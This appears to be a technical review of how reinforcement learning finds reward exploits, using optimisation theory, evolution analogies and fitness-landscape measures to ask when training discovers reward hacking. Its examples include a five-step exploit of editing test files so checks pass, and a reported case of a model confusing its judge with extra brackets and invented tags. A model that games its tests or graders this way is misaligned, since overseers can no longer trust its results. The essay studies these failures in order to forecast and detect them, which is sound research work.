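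Zhang, Balim and Li built almost exactly this situation in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their reward falls with distance from 0 but has small bumps at −0.5 and 0.5, and an action at −0.5 has a 0.5% chance of leading to a state with a reward of 20,000. A learner free to use any distribution developed a peak at each bump and then settled on −0.5. The Gaussian learner stayed at 0, and its distribution kept narrowing. They prove that, under their assumptions, a Gaussian that starts at 0 with a variance of 0.1 has at most a 45% chance of ever reaching the valuable state. If n independent learners must all reach it, the bound becomes 0.45<sup>n</sup>, or about 1 in 2,900 for ten learners.

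Starting with a wide curve doesn't always help. *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization* (2023) illustrates a case where the curve covers both peaks but the gradient still pushes it towards the lower one. *Discrete Action On-Policy Learning with Action-Value Critic* (2020) reports that a Gaussian policy missed the better of two reward peaks in all 100 trials. A policy over a discrete set of actions kept some probability on both peaks until it had enough samples, then settled on the better one.

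Tessler, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019), in *Distributional Policy Optimization*, attribute the failure to the limits of Gaussian (bell-curve) policies. A mixture of two different Gaussians is not a Gaussian, so the straight line between two policies passes through policies that the learner cannot represent. They prove that for any starting Gaussian and any chosen shortfall up to half the best achievable value, there is a problem on which policy-gradient training misses the best value by that amount.

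### An exploit that takes five steps

A language model picks each word from a discrete list, so it can spread its probability over very different behaviours, and a bell curve describes that distribution badly. It has a different difficulty, which is that it may rarely complete an exploit with several steps. Suppose an exploit needs five unusual actions in a row, and the policy takes each with probability 0.1 once it has taken the ones before. At the start of training, the policy has a 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000, chance of completing the exploit in a given rollout. If these probabilities stay the same, a run of 59,000 rollouts has about a 45% chance of containing the complete exploit.

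If partial attempts lose reward, training can make an exploit rarer. Suppose honest work earns 0, the complete exploit earns 1, and an attempt abandoned partway earns −0.1, perhaps because a half-edited test file makes the program crash. At the start of training, the policy begins the exploit in one rollout in ten but completes only one in 10,000 of those attempts. Beginning the exploit has a higher expected reward than honest work only if the policy completes more than about 9% of its attempts, so training makes the first action less likely. Once the probability of that action has fallen to 0.01, the complete exploit occurs only once in a million rollouts.

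Training could in principle avoid the valley even for this exploit. A policy that has already taken four of the actions gains by taking the fifth, so the fifth action could become reliable first, then the fourth, and so on back to the first. However, every rollout faces the first choice and only one in 10,000 reaches the fifth, so the policy will usually learn to avoid the first action long before it learns to complete the exploit.

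If the policy can't adjust the five actions separately, expected reward has a valley. Suppose the policy takes each action independently with the same probability, and taking some but not all of them reduces the reward by 0.1. Expected reward then falls as the probability rises from 0 to about 0.35, and exceeds the level for honest behavior only above about 0.62. If the probability starts at 0.1, training pushes it down. At 0.05, the complete exploit occurs once in 3.2 million rollouts. There would be no valley if the policy could choose to take either all five actions or none.

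### Four kinds of obstacle

Together, the examples suggest a classification by what the policy meets between its ordinary behaviour and the exploit.

| Obstacle | What the policy meets | Version of the five-step exploit | Effect of more rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The exploit is already common, or each step towards it earns more reward | Each action earns a bonus | Small, because discovery is quick anyway |
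| Low starting probability (a plateau) | Partial attempts earn the same as ordinary behaviour, and the complete exploit is rare | Partial attempts cost nothing | The expected wait in updates shrinks in proportion |
| Penalised intermediate steps (a valley) | Partial attempts earn less than ordinary behaviour | Partial attempts cost 0.1 | Helpful only if the policy samples the whole exploit before training suppresses its parts |
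| Behaviour the policy cannot produce | No available setting of the weights makes the exploit at all likely | The third action needs a tool the policy doesn't have | None |

The obstacle to finding an exploit depends on the policy, reward and environment together. A starting model that has seen worked examples of an exploit may face no obstacle to finding it, even if another model would have to cross a plateau first. Training can also change the type of obstacle. For example, a Gaussian policy can narrow until an exploit that was only rare becomes practically unreachable.

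Shared weights can create a valley even if the policy makes only one choice and nothing penalises partial attempts. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, with four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has two adjustable numbers, x and y, and gives the four actions scores of −2y, y, −x and 2x. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. From some starting points, gradient training gets stuck on the action worth 8, even though it uses the exact rewards.

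The mixture argument shows why the policy gets stuck. The policy favors the second action when y is large and positive, and the first when y is large and negative. To switch, it must pass through y = 0, where both actions have a preference of 0 and one of the two worse actions has a preference of at least 0. Its expected reward there is at most about 7.66, less than the 8 it started with. An unrestricted policy that split its choices equally between the two best actions would have an expected reward of 8.5.

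Lin and colleagues pair this example with another in which the same numbers belong to different actions, and training reaches the best action from every starting point. The two policies match the rewards about equally badly, with errors of 14.3 and 14.2, so the quality of the match doesn't predict which one gets stuck. Lin and colleagues prove that training converges when some setting of the adjustable numbers ranks all the actions by reward. Nobody can check this condition for the billions of shared weights in a language model, so the theory doesn't show how common such valleys are in language models.

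A policy with few parameters may also be unable to represent some behaviours. If one action's preference is always the average of two other actions' preferences, its probability can never exceed one third, however large its reward. For language models, the fourth obstacle is more likely to come from the environment or from missing skill. For example, the sandbox may deny write access, the exploit may be longer than the maximum rollout, or it may depend on a fact the model doesn't know.

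### How far rollouts resemble a population

The four obstacles have clear counterparts in evolution, and for one algorithm the match is exact. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, analyse natural policy gradient, a method that underlies the widely used algorithm PPO. When the learner has a single decision to make and knows the rewards exactly, one update changes the probability of action a to

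$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}},$$

where r(a) is the action's reward and η is the learning rate. With π(a) as a type's share of the population and e<sup>ηr(a)</sup> as its fitness, this is the textbook equation for natural selection among asexual types: each type's share grows by its fitness divided by the average fitness.

| Evolving population | Policy in training | Where the match fails |
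|---|---|---|
| Type of individual | Type of rollout | Rollouts all come from one set of weights |
| Share of the population | Probability of the rollout | A policy can give a type a tiny probability without any sampled example of it |
| Population size | Rollouts per update | Rollouts don't reproduce |
| Mutation | Sampling an unusual action | Training changes the probabilities of actions, whereas the models of valley crossing hold mutation rates fixed |
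| Stochastic tunnelling | Sampling the complete exploit in one rollout | Partial attempts leave no descendants |

The most important difference is that policy training lacks inheritance. In the earlier example of a population of 100,000, each single mutant founded a line that added up to about 100 lifetimes, and the second mutation could occur in any of them. A rollout that completes half of an exploit leaves no descendants that could complete the other half. The next rollout starts again from the prompt, with the same probabilities unless an update has changed them. Tunnelling in policy training therefore resembles the much rarer event in which both mutations arise in the same generation.

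On the other hand, the individual steps can be far more likely than mutations. Each extra step in the five-step exploit makes discovery 10 times less likely, compared with 1,000 times for each extra harmful mutation in the population example. A policy can also learn a step for reasons unrelated to the exploit. If it learns to open and edit test files on legitimate tasks, those actions become more likely everywhere, including in rollouts that end in tampering.

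The population models don't include this kind of generalisation, since a success in one line doesn't change the mutation rate in another. Multiplying p<sub>0</sub> by the number of rollouts also leaves it out, so the result is most reliable early in training, before the weights have changed much.

### Guaranteed convergence can take very long

Theorists have studied the plateau most closely in tabular problems, where every action in every state has its own adjustable preference and shared weights play no part. For ordinary policy-gradient training with a softmax, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the slope for one preference:

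$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

V is the total expected reward, d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in that state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The slope includes the action's own probability as a factor, so training hardly changes the preference for a very rare action, even when its advantage is large.

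With two behaviours and a single preference between them, the effect is easy to calculate. If the better behaviour earns Δ more and has probability p, then p grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

One factor of p comes from the slope. The other is there because a change in preference changes a small probability only in proportion to its size. The better behaviour therefore takes about 1/(ηΔp<sub>0</sub>) to make up half of the total. Under the selection equation, which has only one factor of p, it takes about ln(1/p<sub>0</sub>)/(ηΔ). For a starting probability of one in a million, these times are a million and 14, in units of 1/(ηΔ). Both formulas assume exact gradients, so neither includes the wait for a first sample.

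Despite the small slopes, ordinary softmax training eventually reaches the best policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this for tabular problems with exact gradients, provided that training can start in every state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* strengthens this result by showing that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the learner also converges to the best action when rewards are sampled and noisy, with probability 1 and at any constant learning rate, for problems with a single decision and distinct average rewards. As the policy favours one action more, each further success with that action changes the preferences less, so the policy never stops trying others.

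The constant in such results can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state, in which the learner begins with equal probabilities and knows every gradient exactly. The number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

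where |S| is the number of states and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent.

Policy training can get stuck on a chain of states where the best action pays off only if the policy already behaves well in earlier states. Until it does, the best action looks worse than the alternatives, so training lowers its probability. By the time the policy behaves well in the earlier states, the action has become so rare that training barely raises its probability. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates needed to learn the best action in a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed two states earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

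The five-step exploit works the same way, with its first action corresponding to the late state. In the space of all policies, no valley separates the current policy from the exploit, yet training moves away from the exploit until the later steps are reliable. The result is a worst case for a problem designed to be hard, and it doesn't show that exploits in real environments have this structure. But it means that a proof of eventual convergence is almost no help in predicting whether a policy will find an exploit within a few thousand updates.

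### Committing too early

Natural policy gradient avoids this slowness when it has exact gradients, but it can fail permanently when it learns from samples. Mei and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that the policy happens to sample the same mediocre action every time. If the probability of all the other actions then shrinks like 1/t<sup>α</sup> after t updates, the algorithm's committal rate is α. Ordinary softmax training has a committal rate of 1, while natural policy gradient has an infinite one because the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially.

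A simple calculation shows why a committal rate of 1 is the dividing line. If the chance of trying something else falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on with each update, the chance of never having done so after t updates is 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero. If the chance halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the policy has about a 29% chance of never trying anything else. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 for any inferior action isn't guaranteed to find the best one. They also prove that, without outside information, no algorithm in a broad class can both be guaranteed to reach the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t.

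They suggest that this explains why the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its random seed. It also explains why several independent runs help, because the chance that all of them commit to an inferior action falls exponentially with their number. When an exploit exists, one run may commit to intended solutions and never sample the exploit, while another with the same settings finds it early and commits to it.

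The theorem doesn't carry over directly to GRPO. It assumes that every reward is positive and noiseless, and that repeating an action keeps strengthening it. In GRPO, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward produces no update, so repetition alone stops strengthening an action. Mei and colleagues also leave open how limits on the size of updates and penalties for drift change the result.

### Interference between skills

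Shared weights add a kind of plateau that tabular problems don't have. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study a minimal case with two situations and two actions, in which a reward of 1 goes to the action that matches the situation. J<sub>1</sub> and J<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the right action in each. One of the policy's parameters is a general preference for one action over the other, which applies in both situations. Under exact gradients, J<sub>1</sub> changes at the rate

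$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2, \qquad \text{where } g_k = J_k(1-J_k),$$

and J<sub>2</sub> follows the same equation with the roles swapped. The first term is what the policy learns in the first situation. The second is the damage done through the shared parameter.

If J<sub>1</sub> starts at 0.1 and J<sub>2</sub> at 0.3, J<sub>2</sub> rises at a rate of 0.069 while J<sub>1</sub> falls at 0.0027. J<sub>1</sub> stops falling when J<sub>2</sub> approaches 1, but by then it is smaller than at the start, and its own learning term depends on its square. The total reward therefore climbs, flattens for a long time and then climbs again. In simulations that began with low performance, about 20% of runs crossed a plateau on which the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than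 the one before.

Schaul and colleagues show that the plateaus occur only when situations share a parameter and the policy generates its own training data. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, and also when the policy learned from worked examples or randomly chosen actions. Exploration bonuses and similar remedies change the training data the policy generates.

A rare exploit could behave like J<sub>1</sub>. It could become less common only because the policy is learning to do honest work on other prompts, then spread once that learning has finished. A low and falling exploit rate early in a run would then be weak evidence about the rest of the run. It is unclear how often this happens in large networks. Schaul and colleagues note that many complex tasks show no visible plateaus, and that learning one skill often helps with another.

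### Stages in the regret landscape

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) scores each setting of the weights by its regret G, the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable. It measures the setting's complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby settings with almost the same regret shrinks as the allowed difference gets smaller. A simple policy has a small λ, because many nearby settings do about as well.

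Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates it after each rollout. After n rollouts, the learner favours the region with the smallest value of approximately

$$nG + \lambda \log n.$$

Regret counts in proportion to n and complexity only in proportion to its logarithm, so the learner prefers simple, mediocre policies at first and complex, better ones later. If the better policy lowers regret by δG and raises complexity by δλ, the switch comes at the number of rollouts n* for which

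$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

This learner considers all weight settings at once, so a region of low reward can't block it. It fails to choose the better policy only because such a small share of the possible settings produce that policy.

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary gradient training shows the same pattern. They trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically passed through three long phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, but took a route through the cheese if one was available. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition regret fell sharply while estimated complexity jumped. Elliott and colleagues call this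 pattern "opposing staircases". Over 25 runs with the same settings, the average complexity was 29.5 in the first phase, 125.5 in the second and 328.3 in the third.

If δλ is the rise of 96 between the first two phases, the formula predicts the switch at about 8,700 rollouts when the better policy lowers regret by 0.1, and at about 112,000 when it lowers regret by 0.01. These regret values are illustrative, and Elliott and colleagues tested the direction of the changes, not the predicted times. The connection between the idealised learner and gradient training remains unproved. But the timing in the gridworld did respond to incentives. When the discount factor was closer to 1, which reduced the penalty for a detour, the mouse took longer to reach the second phase, and with some settings it skipped that phase.

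Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may work the same way, with a simple, flawed policy persisting until enough data favours a better one. If so, an exploit that is simpler than doing the task as intended should appear early, while one that is more complex but earns more should appear suddenly after a long plateau. The gridworld doesn't test this, because heading for the corner earns less than the best policy, whereas an exploit earns a high reward.

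The weights can keep changing while the reward is flat. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) returned to the gridworld and measured how the landscape around the current weights would shift if training used a particular starting position more often. By changing the training distribution, they found that starting positions that already stood out in the first phase helped cause the transition from the second phase to the third. The network also kept reorganising internally in the final phase, after the mouse's behaviour had become almost constant.

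## Measures of ruggedness and what they predict

Nobody can score every text that a language model might write, or check the whole landscape for valleys and plateaus. Researchers who study evolution and search algorithms have the same difficulty, so they score a sample of solutions and summarise it in a number, usually hoping to learn how hard a problem is without running the full search. If such numbers also worked for policies, a developer could measure an environment and forecast whether training would reach an exploit.

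### Autocorrelation and the NK model

Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and uncorrelated fitness landscapes and how to tell the difference*, measured ruggedness with a random walk. The walk starts at some solution, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, then to a neighbour of that one, and accepts every move whether or not the score improves. The autocorrelation compares scores k steps apart:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_t,\, f_{t+k})}{\operatorname{var}(f_t)}$$

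Here f<sub>t</sub> is the score at step t. The covariance in the numerator measures how much scores k steps apart rise and fall together over the walk, and the variance in the denominator measures how much scores vary overall. ρ(1) is near 1 when neighbours score almost alike, which makes the landscape smooth, and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated. The correlation length, τ = −1/ln ρ(1), is the number of steps after which the correlation falls to about 37%, if it decays exponentially.

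The standard test case is the NK model, which *NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1996) describes as "tunably" rugged. A solution is a string of N bits. Each bit contributes a random number that depends on the bit itself and on K others, and the score is the average of the N contributions. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with N = 3 and K = 1, in which the contributions of the string 110 are 0.75, 0.42 and 0.95, and its score is 0.71. Flipping the first bit changes the first contribution to 0.64 and the third, which also depends on the first bit, to 0.79. The second stays at 0.42, and the score falls to 0.62.

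One flip therefore redraws K + 1 of the N contributions on average and leaves the rest alone. Averaged over many randomly generated landscapes, the one-step autocorrelation is the share left alone:

$$\rho(1) = 1 - \frac{K+1}{N}$$

With N = 100 and K = 4, the correlation between neighbours' scores is 0.95, and the correlation length is about 19.5 steps. Raising K to 19 lowers these to 0.8 and about 4.5 steps. With K = 99, every flip redraws the entire score, so neighbours' scores are unrelated.

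Autocorrelation is undefined when the whole walk stays on a plateau. For example, if a reward is pass or fail and every solution on the walk fails, the variance is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The walk then gives no estimate for the environments where a rare success matters most.

### Distance from the best solution

A smooth landscape can still lead a search the wrong way. In 1995 Forrest and Jones proposed a measure of direction, the fitness-distance correlation. It takes a sample of solutions and computes the ordinary correlation between each one's score f and its distance d from the best solution:

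$$\rho_{FDC} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f, d)}{\sigma(f)\,\sigma(d)}$$

When higher scores are better, a negative value is good news, because scores rise as the distance shrinks. Vuculescu and colleagues give the three classes that Forrest and Jones used:

| Fitness-distance correlation | Class | What a search meets |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or below | Straightforward | Scores tend to rise towards the best solution |
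| Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Difficult | Scores give little guidance |
| 0.15 or above | Misleading | Scores tend to rise away from the best solution |

NK landscapes with K up to 3 are straightforward, and the correlation quickly approaches zero as K rises further. Forrest and Jones found that the correlation predicted the performance of genetic algorithms (searches that imitate evolution) on many problems "where the global maxima are already known", a condition that an exploit meets only after someone has found it.

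A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret when many neighbours have the same score. A search can then move between equally scored neighbours until it finds a way up, even though the correlation suggests that the landscape is too rugged to search.

### Plateaus and local optima

The neutrality rate covers this case by measuring the average share of a solution's neighbours that have exactly the same score. A high rate indicates plateaus, but not whether they have exits. Verel and colleagues therefore walked along plateaus, recorded the best score among the neighbours at each step, and computed the autocorrelation of those scores. The correlation length was about 2 steps on logic puzzles with 16 variables and about 5 steps on those with 64. The exits were not scattered at random, so a search on a plateau could in principle use its neighbours' scores to detect that an exit was close.

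A local optima network summarises a landscape's peaks, or local optima. A researcher runs many hill climbs from different starting points and makes each peak they reach a node. Two nodes are linked if a small random change to one peak, followed by another climb, leads to the other. The network shows how many peaks there are, how many starting points lead to each, and how many links separate an ordinary peak from the best one.

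An exact count of local optima requires scoring every solution. Huang, Mao and Li did this in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) for selected settings of a compiler, a web server and a database. They spent six months measuring 86 million configurations under 32 workloads. The average share of configurations that were local optima ranged from 2.6% for the compiler to 4.2% for the database, close to the 4.4% of an NK landscape with 20 bits and maximum ruggedness.

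The amount of ruggedness didn't predict where the best configuration was. The compiler's 12 workloads had similar distributions of local optima, but their best configurations were on average 9.4 steps apart, nearly half the width of the space.

### Measurements on networks and policies

Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020), in *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, applied autocorrelation to the evolution of neural networks. The networks were image classifiers, not policies. They used four image datasets and three kinds of mutation, which changed the learning settings, the layers' parameters, or the arrangement of layers. For each of the 12 combinations, they took ten walks of 30 steps and ran the evolutionary search ten times. Each step went to the best of three random neighbours, to keep the walk in regions that a real search would visit.

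On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, autocorrelation was clearly above 0.15 for mutations of the learning settings, and nearly all searches went well. For mutations of the layer arrangement, the median fell below 0.15 at lags of three and four steps, and nearly all searches went badly. Autocorrelation and search success agreed broadly as well on the other collections. But Rodrigues and colleagues judged this agreement by comparing plots, and they borrowed the 0.15 threshold from fitness-distance correlation, where it measures something else. If correlation decays steadily, a value of 0.15 at four steps corresponds to a correlation length of only about two steps.

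In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted expected reward around trained policies in 27 standard environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. They changed each policy's weights along two random directions and measured the reward at each point of a grid. Environments that researchers consider easy tended to have broad, smooth peaks. Games with rare rewards had flat or very noisy surfaces.

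They then followed the direction of the policy gradient and counted a drop as a cliff if the reward fell by at least half within a short fixed distance and by at least a quarter of its whole range in that environment. To test whether cliffs affect training, they took 12 policies facing a cliff and 12 others, and trained each briefly with two algorithms. At the cliffs, A2C lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of the reward, depending on the settings. Away from cliffs, it gained reward in seven of eight settings. PPO, which limits how much an update can change the policy, stayed within 0.4% of its starting reward in both groups. Some of the settings were deliberately poor, so the experiment shows that cliffs can hurt training but doesn't measure how often they do.

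Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, examined a more extreme kind of ruggedness. In a chaotic system, two almost identical runs move apart in proportion to e<sup>λt</sup>, while discounting shrinks later rewards in proportion to γ<sup>t</sup>. If λ is larger than −ln γ, the divergence outpaces the discounting. For policies that don't choose at random, they prove only a weak limit on how fast the return J can change with the weights θ:

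$$|J(\theta') - J(\theta)| \le C\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

A smooth function has α of at least 1. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, α is about 0.05, so making a weight change ten times smaller lowers the upper bound on its effect on the return by only about 11%. The return can then be so jagged that it has no slope to follow.

Their test for this needs only samples. They add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights, measure the variance of the return, and repeat with other values of σ. On a log-log plot of variance against σ, the slope is about 2 for a smooth landscape and about 2α for a jagged one. The slope for a simulated pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-jointed pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43.

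The result probably doesn't carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues note that the return is smooth when the number of states is finite, and a model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts. So its expected reward has a slope everywhere, though the slope may be very steep in places.

### A landscape without traps where training still stalls

In a study of language-model-style training, *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) found that a policy can fail even if its landscape has no local optima to trap it. In their task, a policy reads a sequence of symbols, writes one symbol after each, and earns a reward only if the last symbol it writes is correct. The simplest version is parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. The policy is a table that gives the next symbol for each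 combination of position, current input and previous output.

Rubin and Ringel prove that from any such table, a series of single changes that never lower the reward leads to a perfect one, provided the inputs are random and the table may differ at each position. By their counts, about 98% of possible tables for parity with eight inputs score exactly 50%, the same as guessing, and one in 8.4 million is perfect. A search that changed one entry at a time, and accepted changes that left the reward the same, consistently found perfect or nearly perfect tables. Even with exactly calculated updates, reinforcement learning often did much worse, because it couldn't move between tables with equal rewards.

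Redrawing 2% of the table at random every ten updates helped, as did a strong bonus for keeping choices random. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, behaved similarly. At length eight, every run with a weak bonus or none was still at chance accuracy, but with a strong bonus and a curriculum that started from short sequences, five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another reached at least 95%.

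Real traps appeared when Rubin and Ringel made the policy use the same table at every position, or made successive inputs resemble each other. The shared table produced common traps that reduced reward only slightly, while the similar inputs produced deep traps that caught only about 12% of runs. A count of local optima would therefore have predicted trouble in these versions but not in the original, where trouble also occurred.

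### One exploit among a million solutions

Another problem is that exploits can be too rare to affect an average. One example is the space of all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, where neighbours differ in one bit and a string's score is the share of its bits that are 1. The intended solution is all ones, which scores 1. If a flaw in the scoring gives all zeros a score of 2, this exploit is about one millionth of the space and as far as possible from the intended solution.

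| Measure | Without the flaw | With the flaw | Chance that a sample includes the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step autocorrelation | 0.9000 | 0.8997 | About 1% for a walk of 10,000 steps |
| Neutrality rate | 0 | 0 | About 1% for 10,000 random strings |
| Number of local optima | 1 | 2 | About 2% for 1,000 hill climbs reaching it |
| Fitness-distance correlation, measured from all ones | −1.00 | −1.00 | About 1% for 10,000 random strings |
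| Fitness-distance correlation, measured from all zeros | not applicable | +1.00 | The forecaster must already know the exploit |

The flaw changes the exact autocorrelation by 0.0003, and in 99 of 100 walks it changes nothing. The fitness-distance correlation depends on which solution the forecaster knows to measure from. It indicates that the landscape is as straightforward as possible when distance is measured from the intended solution, and as misleading as possible when distance is measured from the exploit. The second result is correct, because an ordinary hill climb almost always moves away from the exploit at all zeros.

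Averages over the space also don't account for how a policy distributes its attempts. On the same landscape, a policy that already produces the all-zeros string in one attempt in ten will find the exploit immediately, while one that produces it in one attempt in a trillion almost certainly never will.

### The choice of neighbours and starting point

Every value in the table is for a search that flips one bit at a time. If a single move could also flip all 20 bits, the exploit would be one move from the intended solution. A language model can make a comparable jump when one unlikely word commits it to a different approach, so the number of edits between two programs can greatly overstate how hard it is for the model to switch from one to the other.

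In robot control, the choice of search space alone can change how rugged the landscape is. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared two search spaces for the same movement tasks. The landscape over lists of joint forces for each moment had many peaks and became more irregular as the movements grew longer, while the peaks looked almost round when the candidates were the weights of a policy network. For the same reason, *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which looks for good piano fingerings, measures autocorrelation and neutrality separately for each way of encoding a fingering. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026), which presents a toolbox for such measures, cites earlier work showing that some of them depend strongly on how one samples the solutions.

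The natural place to measure ruggedness before training is around the policy's starting weights, but a rare exploit barely affects expected reward there. Suppose the exploit's starting probability p<sub>0</sub> is one in a million and it earns 1 more than ordinary behaviour. Nearby weights that double this probability raise expected reward by one millionth. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating an average with a standard error of one millionth takes about 250 billion rollouts. Checking each rollout for the exploit would find it once per million rollouts on average.

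Training also moves the policy away from the region that was measured. The bell-curve policies in the previous section began with a fair chance of hitting the exploit and lost it as they narrowed. A measurement at the start would not have shown this loss.

### Tests against observed reward hacking

No study appears to have measured autocorrelation, fitness-distance correlation, neutrality or local optima before a training run and then checked whether they predicted reward hacking. The closest work measures how sharp the reward is during training.

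Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often means climbing a narrow peak of the proxy reward. If the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. They estimated sharpness by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest fall in expected reward. In one run that trained a language model to summarise posts, sharpness, gradient size and the reward model's errors fell together.

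They saw the reverse when they trained a small model on school mathematics with another model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the model had learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. The gradient grew as the hacking began. A larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without any safeguard. With a penalty for large gradients, its accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% with the usual penalty on drift from the original model.

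The size of the gradient rose only once hacking had begun, so it might help detect hacking but not predict it. It may also miss an important type of exploit. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could have broad, flat peaks that are wrong, although they didn't find any. Tampering with a test file could produce such a peak, because a model can write the tampering in many ways and still get full marks.

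*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about image generators. It treats reward hacking as movement in directions where tiny changes to an image bring large gains in reward. It too takes its measurements during training, tracking the sharpness of the reward model alongside true human preference.

### Ranking environments

Defenders of landscape measures can argue that a forecaster doesn't always need to locate the exploit. It may be enough to rank environments by how likely training is to get stuck or become unstable, and there is some evidence that the measures can do this. The broad peaks that Sullivan and colleagues saw roughly matched the environments' reputation for being easy. Their plots for Montezuma's Revenge and two other games also showed higher peaks nearby that training had missed, so a plot can occasionally reveal a high-scoring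 behaviour before the policy finds it.

Measuring ruggedness can also improve a search while it runs. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) correlates the distances between recent solutions with the differences in their scores. When the correlation is low, the method strengthens a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too quickly. This consistently improved results on one family of yes-or-no optimisation problems.

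The distribution of scores may offer a clue to the type of obstacle. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) examined programs written with the help of language models for several tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, most programs did badly, a few did extremely well, and almost none fell in between. A learner facing this task would get little credit for partial progress. But the gap is visible only because the sample already contains some successes.

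Ranking environments by difficulty also doesn't establish whether exploits should appear earlier or later in harder ones. Ruggedness on the way to an exploit would delay the exploit, but ruggedness on the way to the honest solution could make the exploit appear earlier. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the rewarded word spread fastest when the model could hardly ever do the intended task. An environment that looks hard could therefore be especially prone to hacking.

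The measures are more useful once someone knows the exploit. An experimenter can write partial versions of it, score each one, and see whether a plateau or a valley lies in the way and how long or deep it is. An exploit that combines five separate changes to a program has at most 32 versions to score. The scores don't measure how often the policy would write each version, so the experimenter can't use them to predict how long discovery will take.

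## How exploration reaches an exploit

Knowing how a partial exploit scores doesn't tell a forecaster how often the policy will write the complete one. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p, then n rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one sighting is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\approx\; 1-e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small p. An even chance of a sighting takes about 0.7/p rollouts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives an example of how sharply the chance depends on p. In 256 attempts, a behaviour with p = 0.01 turns up at least once with probability 0.92, while one with p = 0.0001 does so with probability 0.025. A run of 59,000 rollouts, the length used in earlier examples, has a 95% chance of containing an exploit whose p is one in 20,000.

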